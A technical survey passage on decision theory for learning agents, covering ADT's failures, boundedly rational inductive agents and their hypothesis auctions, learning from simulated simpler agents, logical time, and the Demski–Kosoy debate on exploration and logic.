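According to *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, ADT succeeds mainly on problems in which the agent can outthink its predictor. In the earlier example, the payoff was the amount taken plus 10q, where q was the market's probability that the agent takes the 5. The standard agent learned from exploration to take the 10, so it received about 10 per round instead of 15.

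A linked embedder puts a strategy into both places where the agent appears, its choice and the market's prediction of that choice. It returns 15 for "always take the 5" and 10 for "always take the 10", so an agent that uses it takes the 5 in every round and receives 15.

However, the agent has to choose the linked embedder, and optimism can lead it to choose a different one. Suppose the list also contains an unlinked embedder, which changes only the choice and leaves the market's prediction about the real agent as it is. If the agent always takes the 5, the unlinked embedder returns 20 for switching to the 10, which is more than 15. It also passes the filter, because plugging in the agent itself changes nothing. But if the agent always takes the 10, the unlinked embedder returns only 10, and the linked one looks better.

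The two offers match when q is one half. Both embedders then offer 15, the agent takes each action half the time, and its average payoff is 12.5. It does better than the standard agent but never gets the 15 offered.

### Shocks that are always about to stop

ADT also needs its list of embedders to be finite. Suppose a button gives an electric shock whenever the agent presses it, and the list includes "the button pays 1 every time", "it gives one shock and then pays 1 every time", "it gives two shocks and then pays 1 every time", and so on. Each shock rules out one account, but infinitely many remain, including one in which the next press pays 1. An optimistic agent therefore keeps pressing forever.

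One suggested fix is to penalise complicated embedders, as some bandit algorithms do when there are infinitely many levers. Writing down the number n takes about log₂ n bits. If the penalty is 0.05 per bit, the offer of 1 falls below a safe payoff of 0.5 after about 1,000 shocks, and the agent stops pressing. But it would also stop if the shocks were going to end after 5,000 presses, so it could permanently give up on the better option, as a Bayesian agent can.

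### A theorem that failed

Even with a single embedder that describes the world correctly, ADT can do worse than the strategies on its list. The original theory included a theorem that the agent does at least as well as each of these strategies in the long run, but the proof contained a mistake. The theorem's conditions also excluded most games, and even the task of predicting a sequence of bits.

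The original theory's proof went wrong by assuming that if two strategies earn the same, a mixture of them behaves like either one. A matching game shows why this fails. The agent and an opponent each go left or right, and the agent gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent but makes its own random draw. "Always left" and "always right" both get 1, but the theory's rule mixes equally good strategies, so the agent goes left half the time and gets only 0.5 on average.

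A different choice rule wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes the agent won't take. One box is plain, and the other is shiny and itself worth $10, so the agent can never get more than $10. After each round, it can calculate what a fixed strategy would have received if the prediction had stayed the same. The box it left behind always held the $1,000, so it ends up taking each box about half the time. "Always plain" and "always shiny" both appear to be worth about $505 per round, while the agent averages about $5. It would actually get $10 per round if it always took the shiny box.

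### Playing chicken against a copy

A conjecture made after the theorem failed was that ADT does as well on average as an agent that knows the true embedder from the start and always plays its best strategy. The condition was that no embedder on the list would have rewarded optimising for a different one.

The game of chicken turned out to be a counterexample. Two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves gets 0.8, one who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and both get 0 if they crash. Both drivers are copies of the same ADT agent, and can swerve, go straight, or swerve with 90% probability. Two of the possible embedders are called Copy and Delusion:

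- Copy uses the strategy for both drivers. The best strategy is to swerve 90% of the time, which yields 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.
- Delusion uses the strategy for one driver and leaves the other as the real agent. If the real agent swerves 90% of the time, going straight yields 0.9.

An agent that always used Copy would therefore switch to Delusion, but if it always used Delusion, Copy would offer more. The two offers match if the agent uses Copy 90% of the time. The other driver then swerves in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rounds, so Delusion also offers 0.81. But the drivers are copies, so they use Delusion in the same rounds and crash. The agent therefore averages 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73.

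*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* had found a worse result with a third embedder, Spoofer, in which the other driver responds to whatever strategy the agent tries. Spoofer returns 1 for always going straight, because the other driver would learn to swerve. Both copies might therefore go straight every time. This can't happen if embedders must give similar payoffs to any two agents that end up acting alike, as the original theory required. Spoofer then can't return 1 for "always straight" and 0 for an agent that always goes straight, so the filter removes it.

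*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) adds a filter to handle Delusion. For each embedder, the filter compares the payoff from plugging in the best strategy with the payoff from plugging in the agent itself, given that the agent chooses that strategy. For Delusion, the first payoff is 0.81 and the second is 0 because the other driver also goes straight. For Copy, both are 0.81.

The conditional estimate can be badly wrong if the agent almost never chooses the strategy, and a wealthy trader could exploit this. The filter therefore multiplies the difference by the probability that the agent uses the embedder. If the agent uses Delusion 10% of the time, the product is 0.081, which exceeds any small tolerance, so the agent has to use Delusion less. An embedder that the agent definitely won't use always passes the filter.

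*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* uses this filter and a stronger version of the original one to prove a version of the conjecture for a finite list of embedders. The agent's average shortfall relative to always playing the true embedder's best strategy tends to zero if the true embedder is on the list and passes both filters in the limit. The market's estimates of the actual payoff and of the best strategy's payoff must also be accurate on average.

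The proof doesn't extend easily to a growing list. If the list gains one embedder per round, the tolerance in round n must shrink faster than 1/n, and the true embedder may then fail its own test. The post calls this the largest obstacle, since even for a finite list nobody knows how quickly the true embedder's error shrinks.

The new filter also undoes ADT's success against the weak predictor if the unlinked embedder is on the list. When q is one half, the linked embedder returns 15 for "always take the 5", but a real agent that takes the 5 in that round gets only 5 + 5 = 10, so the linked embedder fails the filter. The unlinked embedder passes because it returns 15 for taking the 10, which is what the agent gets. The agent then moves towards taking the 10 in every round and ends up with about 10, like the standard agent. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* suggests that a stricter filter might turn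 ADT into something like the standard agent, which is what happens in this problem.

### Promises instead of embedders

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) keeps the optimism without using embedders. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one, and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The options can differ from round to round. The theory doesn't define rewards for options the agent didn't pick.

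A hypothesis consists only of a recommended option for each round and a promised reward for taking it. The agent also estimates its own reward in each round, and it rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promised reward is higher than that estimate. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking its recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over all its tests, of the actual reward minus the promised reward.

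Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** For every positive number ε, however small, there must be a round after which the average of (estimate − reward) over all rounds so far is always at most ε.
- **Coverage.** If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis's record must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

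An agent can't ignore a hypothesis that promises a high reward by keeping its own estimate low, because it would then be rejecting the hypothesis without having tested it. It also can't raise its estimate to match every promise, because its rewards would fall short of its estimates. The agent never has to test a hypothesis that it rejects only finitely often, such as one that recommends a poor option and promises a correspondingly low reward.

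Promises serve some of the same purposes as random trials. Suppose some rounds offer a choice between rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, and others a choice between 0.6 and 0.9. One policy always takes the larger reward. Another takes the larger reward in the first type of round but the smaller one in the second. If the agent tests the better policy only in the first type of round and the worse policy only in the second, the better policy averages 0.4 and the worse one averages 0.6. Random testing would make the comparison fair, and so would promises. In the second type of round, the better policy promises 0.9 and the worse one promises 0.6, so the agent has to test the higher promise or accept it.

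### An auction among hypotheses

To show that a computable BRIA exists, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that auctions each decision. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without bound, but the average amount the agent hands out per round tends to zero.

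Suppose a cautious hypothesis recommends the 5 and promises 0.5, while a bold one recommends the 10 and promises 0.9. Both start with nothing, and each receives an allowance of 1/n after round n. The 5 really pays 0.5, but this time the 10 pays nothing. The cautious hypothesis wins the tie in round 1, always breaks even or better, and bids 0.5 from then on. The bold one does much worse:

| Round | Bold hypothesis's wealth | Its bid | The agent takes |
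|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | The 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | The 10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The 10 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | The 5 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | The 10 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | The 5 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.37 | The 5 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.51 | The 10 |

The bold hypothesis next wins in rounds 13, 22, 36 and 60. It has to save more than 0.5 from a shrinking allowance before each new test, so in the long run the round number of each test is about 65% higher than that of the one before. In a million rounds, the agent takes the 10 only 27 times and loses 13.5 units of payoff. With forced exploration at 1%, it would lose about 5,000.

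If the 10 does pay 1, as in the original problem, the bold hypothesis makes a profit of 0.1 in round 2 and wins every round after that. A wealthy hypothesis that favours the 5 can block the bold hypothesis only by outbidding it in the auction, and must then pay more than the reward it collects. In a logical inductor, by contrast, the wealthy trader could hold down the estimate for the 10 and get its money back every time.

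The auction also limits the losses from the endless list of shocks. No winning hypothesis can go into debt, so the total amount by which winning bids exceed rewards is at most the total allowance. If the ith hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n, infinitely many hypotheses share about 24 units over a million rounds. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.5. The winning bid is then at least 0.5 from round 2 onwards, so the agent can lose only about 24 units in total to hypotheses that predict an end to the shocks, however many there are.

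The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes time proportional to at most g(t) in round t, the auction can run in time g(t) × q(t), where q grows without limit but arbitrarily slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that g(t) alone is not enough unless the agent almost always expects the maximum reward. If it were enough, a hypothesis could simulate the agent, promise a reward of 1, and always recommend an option that the agent doesn't take. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it.

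### Bets on digits of pi

The main guarantee, proved by Oesterheld and colleagues, applies when the agent can efficiently compute a number L in each round and identify an option that yields at least L whenever the agent takes it. L may change from round to round. In the limit, a BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of L. The proof considers a hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L. Because the option always yields at least L when taken, the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimate is at least L in every round, and since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also be at least the average of L in the limit.

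This guarantee covers the two-box problem on which ADT failed. The shiny box is worth $10 whenever the agent takes it, so a BRIA learns to average at least $10 (after scaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1). Under this theory, the contents of a box that the agent leaves behind don't count, so it doesn't matter that the money was always in the other box.

A similar theorem covers logical uncertainty. Suppose that in round t the agent can either bet on the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ or take a guaranteed payment. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, while the guaranteed payment is 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds. An agent that can't predict the digits should bet in odd rounds and take the guaranteed payment in even rounds, for an average of 0.6. Always betting or always taking the guaranteed payment would average 0.5.

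A BRIA learns to do this as follows:

1. One hypothesis recommends the guaranteed payment and promises exactly that amount. It always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds.
2. Another recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent kept rejecting it, it would have to test it infinitely often. The bets would pay 0.5 on average, so the record would rise instead of falling. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49 in every round.
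3. The same argument works for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5, so in the limit the estimate is at least 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds.
4. The agent can't overestimate on average, so it must earn at least 0.6 per round. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by making the right choice in almost every round.

The second step assumes that the agent's tests don't fall on rounds with an unusual number of 0s. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore require the digits to look random to anything with the agent's computing power, including the procedure that decides when to test. The digits of pi seem to meet this condition, although nobody has proved it. As with logical induction, the theorem concerns the limit, so the agent may bet badly for a long time first.

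### Games, and tests that others can foresee

Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs learn to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. This follows from the main guarantee if the predictor is accurate, because the opaque box then pays the large sum whenever the agent takes it alone. It is consistent with Bell and colleagues' result that endless exploration leads to taking both boxes, because that result assumes the predictor can't foresee the exploration.

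Whether the predictor foresees a test matters in the version with 10q. A BRIA is guaranteed only 10 there, since taking the 5 could pay as little as 5. Suppose the agent usually takes the 5 and gets 15, and a hypothesis recommends the 10 with a promise of 16. If the predictor foresees the test, q is 0 in that round, the 10 pays 10, and the hypothesis loses 6, so the agent can keep taking the 5. If the predictor doesn't foresee the test, the 10 pays nearly 20, the hypothesis makes a profit, and the agent has to take its recommendations into account. The auction tests hypotheses deterministically, so only a powerful enough predictor could foresee the tests.

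Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two BRIAs playing each other. For any pattern of joint play in which both players average more than they could guarantee themselves by sticking to one action, there are two BRIAs whose play converges to something as close to that pattern as one likes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a player can guarantee itself only 1, by defecting, while mutual cooperation gives each player 2. Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate almost all the time, even though each one pursues only its own reward in the current round.

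The proof relies on when the players test hypotheses. In, say, 98% of rounds, both players cooperate and neither tests anything. In the rest, one player tests its hypotheses while the other defects. Both estimate 1.9 in every round, slightly less than they earn on average. A player earns only 1 each time it tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3, so that hypothesis's record falls without limit and the player can keep rejecting it.

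These tests never reveal that defecting against a cooperator yields 3, as a random trial would. A player gets 3 when it defects while the other is testing cooperation, but it isn't testing any of its own hypotheses in that round. Cooperation is possible because coverage doesn't require tests to be representative. But the theorem shows only that some BRIAs cooperate. It also covers a pair that cooperate in 10% of rounds and defect in the rest, averaging 1.1 each, and it gives no reason to expect the better outcome.

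Oesterheld and colleagues accept that an agent with a private source of randomness could test its options fairly, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on having one. They also object to judging agents by regret. In their example, the agent takes option A with probability p. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B always pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. An agent that always takes B gets 0.25 and has no regret. A rule that minimises regret would pick the policy with the lowest reward. This objection is strong where the payoffs depend on the agent's policy, as here, but has no force in an ordinary bandit problem.

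They also considered building a theory directly on logical inductors, but rejected this because of the problem with untaken actions that Garrabrant described. They conjecture that a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration could be used to construct a BRIA, so forced exploration would be one way to meet their requirements.

### Infinite testing without random trials

A BRIA has no exploration rate and needs no random numbers, but it must keep testing options. Suppose its reward estimate stays below the maximum of 1, and some option is available in every round. One hypothesis always recommends that option and promises a reward of 1. The agent rejects this hypothesis in every round, so it must take the option infinitely often. Testing can stop only if the agent comes to expect the maximum reward. This may happen in the 5-and-10 problem, where taking the 10 gives a reward of 1 and no hypothesis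 can promise more. Cohen and colleagues needed a similar exception, the No Heaven assumption, for their theorem that asymptotically optimal agents try everything.

The average loss from testing approaches zero because the allowance per round does. As with density-zero exploration, there is no minimum rate, since a smaller allowance also works if its total is infinite. The delays can also be just as long. With an allowance of 1/(n × i²), the hundredth hypothesis on the list needs more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ rounds to accumulate 0.5 from its allowance alone. If the safe option yields 0.5, a correct hypothesis that far down the list might not be tested until then.

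Neither theory protects against traps. ADT optimises each choice separately and has no natural way to handle a sequence of choices that affect each other. Oesterheld and colleagues state that their agent is myopic, meaning that it aims for the highest reward in the present round regardless of the effect on later rounds.

In the earlier example of a trap, the safe action yields 0.9 per round, and the fatal action yields 1 today and 0 in every later round. The hypothesis that recommends the fatal action and promises 1 is right about today, so the agent has no reason to reject it. After taking the fatal action, the agent still counts as a BRIA if it lowers its estimates to 0. The guarantee of 0.9 no longer applies, because the safe action no longer yields 0.9. Even if the fatal action yielded 0 today as well, some hypothesis would still promise 1 for it, and the agent would have to test that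 promise.

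## Can an agent learn from what simpler agents did on other problems?

An agent that faces a choice only once can't learn by trying each option, but it may be able to work out what happened to other agents. In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, a reader suggested that most of the exploration a logical inductor learns from is done by similar but simpler agents. These agents are programs, so a larger agent can compute what they did and what they received even if they don't exist anywhere in the physical world.

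### A brain of size 10^1000

The reader's example is an agent with a brain of size 10^1000 that faces the 5-and-10 problem once. It is large enough to simulate an agent with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same problem, so it can learn how the action relates to the payoff.

One simulation may not be enough. If the smaller agent takes the 5, the larger one learns nothing about the 10. Some of the smaller agents therefore have to explore. Suppose there is one agent for each power of ten, all with the same design, and an exploration rule makes each of them take the 10 with a probability of 1% even if it expects to get nothing. There are 999 agents smaller than the one in the example. About ten of them should take the 10 because of the rule, and the chance that none does is only about 0.004%. If the work of running an agent is proportional to the size of its brain, simulating all 999 uses about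 11% of the large agent's capacity. (The smallest would be too simple to represent the choice at all, but that removes only a few cases.)

Learning from simpler agents needs no new mathematics. In the earlier sections, n numbered the rounds in one agent's life, but it can equally be the number of days an agent runs its market before making its only choice. "Agent n takes the 10" is still a sentence about what a program outputs, and the deductive process can settle it for small n before a larger agent has to choose. Traders who bet against the 10 lose money whenever one of these agents explores. About 99% of the agents take the 10 in their only round, just as the single agent in the original setting learned to take it in about 99% of its rounds.

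The proposal also answers the complaint that when an agent explores in a one-off decision, no later rounds can benefit from the information. Larger agents can benefit from it, although the agent that explores gets nothing in return. The reader accepted that each agent still has some chance of exploring into an irreversible mistake, but expected that few would. The post's author found the idea interesting and agreed that it would help an agent learn faster, but replied that this "wouldn't make it explore less".

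### How a pattern passes from one problem to another

The simpler agents don't have to face exactly the same problem. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) describes an agent that forecasts the result of its decision from similar problems small enough for it to compute, including the same game played by agents with less time to think. Demski has also pointed out that if we give a new logical inductor a long time to think about one question, it spends that time on all sorts of other questions, which improves its rules of thumb.

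The traders determine which cases are relevant, so nobody has to give the agent a list. They can do this because each trader is a program that can apply one betting rule to many problems. Suppose two traders start with $1 each. The first bets that every payoff will be the amount taken divided by ten, and the second bets that the smaller amount will pay in full and the larger amount will pay nothing. If a small agent must then choose between 3 and 8, the market's expected payoff for taking the 8 is 0.40.

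- The first trader spends its dollar on 2.5 contracts at 40 cents each.
- The second trader sells 1.67 contracts, which is as many as it could cover if the payoff turned out to be 1.

The small agent explores, takes the 8 and receives 0.8. The first trader now has $2 and the second has 33 cents. When a larger agent later has to choose between 5 and 10, the first trader has six times as much money to bet on its estimate for the 10, although no agent has taken a 10 yet.

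Other traders can just as easily bet on a bad pattern. One might agree with the first trader about every agent up to size 10^999, but bet that an agent of size 10^1000 will get nothing for taking the 10. It would win as much money on the simulated cases as the first trader. The logical induction criterion allows wrong prices on any particular day, and an agent with a single decision to make relies on the prices of a single day. Giving less starting money to traders with longer programs would help only a little, because "10^1000" takes very few symbols to write.

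The simpler agents therefore give the large agent good evidence about its first try, but the theory doesn't guarantee that the market will use that evidence correctly on that try.

### When the simpler agents are different

Even a sensible pattern can mislead if size itself affects the payoff. Suppose an agent can accept a safe payoff of 0.5 or attempt a puzzle that pays 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and only a brain of size 10^1000 or more can solve the puzzle. Every smaller agent that attempts it fails, so the market correctly prices those attempts at 0. The large agent sees the same low price for its own attempt and takes the safe payoff. A trader betting that large agents would succeed couldn't profit until one of them made an attempt. The opposite mistake could be fatal, since an action that was safe for every smaller agent may still kill a larger one.

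Size also matters if someone is predicting the agents. Take the earlier example in which the payoff was the amount taken plus 10q, where q was the predicted probability of taking the 5. Suppose the predictor can simulate every agent up to size 10^999 and assumes that larger ones will behave as the smaller ones usually do. A small agent then gets 15 for taking the 5 and 10 for taking the 10, so the small agents learn to take the 5. The predictor therefore expects an agent larger than 10^999 to take the 5 too, whatever it really does. That agent would get about 15 for taking the 5 and about 20 for taking the 10, so the smaller agents' results no longer describe its payoffs. Whether it should follow their example anyway is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem.

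Simulating smaller agents also has the limits of random exploration. In Troll Bridge, the simulated explorers get blown up too, so the large agent learns from them that crossing is bad. If none of the smaller agents explores, the wealthy trader can bet against the 10 at every agent size as safely as it did in every round.

### Asking the traders about each action

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen describes a second way to learn from earlier agents, which he credits partly to Garrabrant. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) The standard agent has one set of prices and obtains its estimate for each action by division. In Benson-Tilsen's design, the agent asks the traders a separate question about each action:

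1. For each action that agent n could take, the agent gives that action to every trader as an input.
2. The traders place bets on what the world would be like if agent n took that action. This produces a separate set of prices for each action.
3. The agent uses each set of prices to estimate the payoff of the corresponding action, and chooses on that basis.
4. Later agents compute which action agent n took. They judge each trader only by the bets it made when that action was its input.

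In this design, the agent takes its estimate for an action directly from the prices for that action. This avoids the standard agent's division, which magnifies small price errors when the action is unlikely.

But the fourth step still leaves predictions about untaken actions unscored. Suppose every earlier agent took the 5. One trader predicts a payoff of 0.5 when its input is 5 and 1 when its input is 10. Another predicts 0.5 and 0. Their records are identical because the agent has scored only their predictions about the 5. If the second trader has more money, the next agent will also take the 5, and the second trader's wrong prediction about the 10 will again go unscored. Benson-Tilsen expects the design to suffer from spurious counterfactuals for this sort of reason, and offers it as a natural baseline without claiming that it solves the problem.

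The separate questions could still help if the agents face varied problems. A trader that always undervalues the larger amount would lose money on any problem where an agent took the larger amount. But some agent has to take the larger amount first, and no rule in this design makes one do so.

### Logical time

Demski uses the term "logical time" for the order in which computations depend on one another. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and chooses another move. The imagined game is earlier in logical time than the real one, because her real move depends on how the imagined game ended. Demski presents this as an aid to intuition and isn't looking for a formal definition. When a commenter suggested calling it "functional" time, Demski said he liked the paradox in the original name, since logical truths are timeless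 but any system that proves them has to do so in some order.

An agent that wants to predict something tries to be later than it in logical time. When two agents try to predict each other, each tries to be the later one. Trying to be later isn't always wise. In the game of chicken, a driver does better by being earlier, since an opponent who foresees that she will go straight has a reason to swerve.

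Demski concludes that in logical time all games are iterated games. Two agents who play the Prisoner's Dilemma only once can each look at how smaller versions of the other behaved, so they can use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Suppose each agent cooperates if the next smaller version of its opponent cooperated, and the smallest versions cooperate unconditionally. Then agents of every size cooperate, and the two large agents get 2 each instead of 1.

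The standard logical inductor agent learns from smaller agents what its opponent is likely to do, but it chooses by looking only at the payoff of its own decision. According to Demski, such agents roughly end up in a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither player could gain by departing from its part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such pattern is mutual defection, which gives each agent a lower payoff than mutual cooperation would.

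Agents that do treat the game as iterated face a different problem. By the folk theorem, almost any outcome of a repeated game can be an equilibrium, including nearly constant defection. An agent's behaviour both responds to what its opponent has done and teaches the opponent what to expect, and nobody has a good account of how to do both at once. One reader suggested that agents learn to play the single game over many rounds without remembering earlier ones. Demski answered that players without memory can't learn, and that if the learning method has a memory, it can again teach the opponent what to expect. In chicken, for example, the method could check whether going straight trains the other driver to swerve and, if it does, always go straight.

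Two agents also need not imagine the same series of earlier games. Another commenter, dranorter, raised this using Parfit's hitchhiker. A man stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver for a ride to town, and the driver, an expert at reading faces, sees that he is lying. Repeating the promise won't help, because he is still the person who just lied. He needs to show that he has since thought about versions of himself who lied and were left to die, and has changed as a result. That would be easier if he and the driver had the same past cases in mind, but agents may be unable to agree on the cases, or may have no incentive to.

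Earlier cases also can't show with certainty what a later agent will do. A small market can forecast a much larger agent well if agents of that type have settled into a reliable pattern. But Demski notes that any forecast made without running the agent has some chance of being wrong, so the larger agent's behavior always adds a little information.

### Many tries before the first one

In a 2019 public exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, Demski developed the idea into a broader claim about intelligent agents. He argued that an agent ultimately cares about reward, but can learn a great deal by predicting what it will see, because it gets far more feedback on its predictions than on its actions. Predictive accuracy is somehow a useful guide to which ideas will lead to good actions. He proposed that logic could similarly be a third source of feedback, alongside reward and prediction. An agent can set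 itself puzzles, check its answers, and keep the ways of thinking that work.

A learner that relies on physical experience alone can't expect to succeed at its first attempt at something new. An agent that also learns from logic can practise on imagined situations before its first real attempt, as long as it can tell which of them resemble the real one. For example, a player that understands the rules of chess can improve by playing against itself, limited only by thinking time. If an agent picked up chess very quickly, Demski would suspect that it was internally learning from hypothetical games.

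He adopted Jack Gallagher's criterion for theories of this kind. The theorist should treat a decision problem as part of a sequence, so that it makes sense to ask whether the agent learns. But the agent shouldn't be told the sequence, because that would give the agent the theorist's view of which cases are alike.

Demski's own averaging decision theory failed this test. It chose the strategy with the best average result over the sequence so far. Suppose a stranger asks for $100 because a certain digit of pi is odd, and explains that if it had been even, he would have paid $10,000 to anyone he predicted would hand over the $100. If half the digits in the sequence are odd, agents who pay gain an average of $4,950. If 99.5% are odd, they lose an average of $49.50. The theory's choice therefore depended on how the agent's trainers had put the sequence together, which shifted the problem from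 the agent to them.

### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy first objected that Demski was describing what might happen inside an agent without stating what the agent was supposed to achieve. She starts from a criterion, usually a bound on regret, and looks for an algorithm that meets it. Theorists can show in natural models how prediction helps an agent get reward, but she knew of nothing comparable for logic. She didn't rule out the idea, but wanted a criterion that would make it precise. She also rejected the contrast between agents that learn from experience and agents that get things right the first time. If learning theory proves that a level of performance is impossible, it is impossible for every agent, including one that uses logic.

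Her second objection was that the agent has to learn the rules from the physical world. It can't practise chess in its head until it has learned how chess works. Kosoy took the same view of decision theory as a whole in a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard*, arguing that the usual approach is confused because it separates learning a model of the world from deciding what to do given the model. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the theorist assumes that the agent knows how the predictor behaves, and doesn't ask how the agent could have learned this.

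This second objection limits what simulated agents can do about traps. Simulating a smaller agent that takes the 10 requires a program for the payoff as well as one for the agent. The 5-and-10 problem includes the payoff program. An agent that wants to know what would happen if it fired a nuclear arsenal has to rely on its own model of weapons and climate. It can simulate a million agents who fire one, but if the model is wrong, all million results will be wrong in the same way.

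Demski replied that he had discussed criteria at length, and that he and Kosoy used them for different purposes. He thought she had a fairly fixed notion of regret and wanted algorithms that kept it low, while he was still looking for a notion of regret that captured what he was trying to understand. For example, he said that whether or not logical induction improves any bound on reward, it had helped him understand how mathematicians can reasonably believe a conjecture before anyone proves it. Kosoy answered that she did both, and that refining the criterion was important to her too.

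Demski agreed that an agent needs physical experience to learn chess, but he claimed that this experience could be enough to teach it the rules, perhaps indirectly, and still be far too little to teach it to play well. The two positions are compatible here, because Kosoy accepted that the bottleneck is sometimes computing time rather than experience, and Demski's argument concerns only those cases.

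Kosoy and Demski still disagreed about the role of formal logic. Kosoy pointed out that an agent can run any program for only a limited time, and doubted that proving theorems about programs it can't finish running would lead to anything workable. Demski proposed that the agent test its ways of reasoning on programs it can finish, then apply the successful ones to programs it can't. A logical inductor does this when it assigns probabilities to the possible outputs of a long computation. A reader of the exchange wondered whether agents would use test cases, since they might instead prove bounds on how well their methods perform.

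### Learning to read source code

Demski was interested in logic partly because of games between agents who know each other's programs, where even a single meeting has some features of a repeated game. Kosoy suggested studying a population of learning agents instead. Each pair plays one game, and each player sees the other's source code. Two agents may never meet again, but each agent plays many games, so it can learn from experience what different kinds of code tend to do, without having to prove anything about them.

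She also described a game that is played once but resembles a repeated game. Each player submits a program, which receives the other's program as input. Both programs run at the same time and must always have a current answer. At each step, the run has a fixed chance of ending, and the current answers then become the players' moves. One possible program starts with "cooperate", simulates its opponent, and copies the opponent's answers as they appear.

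Suppose an opponent's defection takes ten steps to change the copying program's answer. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2. A program that always defects gets 3 if the run ends within those ten steps, and 1 otherwise. If each step has a 1% chance of being the last, the run ends that early 9.6% of the time, and the defector averages 1.19. If the chance is 10%, the run ends that early 65% of the time, and the defector averages 2.30. Cooperation is therefore stable only if the programs usually have enough time to respond to each other.

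### Turing reinforcement learning

Kosoy's other suggestion, which she called half-baked, was Turing reinforcement learning. She imagines a reinforcement learner connected to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. The learner starts out knowing that the computer gives consistent answers. Its hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, one might specify only that part of the environment behaves like the output of a particular program. The learner decides which programs are worth running, and when.

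Her main example, with numbers added here, shows how such an agent could learn by thinking. Suppose a lock has a new code every day, and the agent has one minute to enter it after seeing that day's serial number. A short program, P₁, computes the code from the serial number but takes ten minutes. A much longer program, P₂, gives the same answers in a second. Suppose also that P₁ takes 20 bits to describe and P₂ takes 1,000, and that each observation doubles the odds of a correct hypothesis against its rivals.

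The agent needs only about 20 days of watching the lock to learn that P₁ describes it, but P₁ is too slow to use. Learning from the lock alone that P₂ describes it would take about 1,000 days. But the agent can also run both programs on made-up serial numbers in its free time. It can make about 140 comparisons a day, so in about a week it can collect 1,000 and conclude that the programs agree. After about 20 days, it knows that the lock follows P₁ and that P₂ gives the same answers, so it can use P₂ to open the lock.

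Kosoy thought this could plausibly become a precise criterion of the kind she had asked Demski for. The agent should be able to exploit any combination of a mathematical hypothesis and a physical one, given enough computations to learn the first and enough real observations to learn the second. The number of each it needs depends on the complexity of the corresponding hypothesis. Demski agreed that this would capture part of what he had in mind.

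An agent can test a mathematical hypothesis about simpler agents, such as "Agents of this design who take the 10 receive 1 from this payoff program", by computation and without risking anything. But no amount of simulation can test the physical hypothesis that the choice the agent faces works like this payoff program.

Kosoy later came to think Demski's idea about logical time was more powerful than she had realised. Her more recent work on what she calls metacognitive agents divides learning into a logical part, which is like doing thought experiments, and a physical part, which uses what the logical part has learned to avoid traps. The computing power available for the logical part plays the role of logical time. She still has no solution for agents that meet once, can read each other's source code, and must learn what source code means from many other meetings.

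## Does shared experience reduce exploration or only divide it?

The reader who proposed learning from simpler agents expected few of them to explore disastrously, while the author of *Musings on Exploration* replied that the usual rule still requires infinitely many exploratory actions over all time. Both can be right, because they are counting different things. Three quantities matter here:

- how much each agent explores
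- how much exploration happens over the whole sequence of agents
- how many rounds of its own an agent goes through before it acts well

### One decision each

Suppose each agent makes a single decision, and agent n explores with probability 1/n. The share of agents that explore tends to zero, but new explorers keep appearing. Their expected total number grows without limit, just as the expected number of explorations does for a single agent exploring at this rate. It is about 14 for the first million agents and 21 for the first billion.

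The third quantity improves the most. Suppose a wealthy trader bets against the 10, and its fifth loss ruins it. The expected number of explorations reaches five at about agent 83. Later agents start with an accurate price for the 10, so nearly all of them take it in their only round. A single agent playing the same sequence would explore just as often, but it would need about 83 rounds to reach the accurate price.

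Whether sharing reduces the total depends on the comparison. Take 1,000 agents that each make 1,000 decisions:

| Arrangement | Expected explorations per agent | Expected total | Own rounds before acting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns alone and keeps its own count | 7.5 | 7,485 | About 83 |
| The agents take turns and share one record and one count | 0.014 | 14 | One at most |
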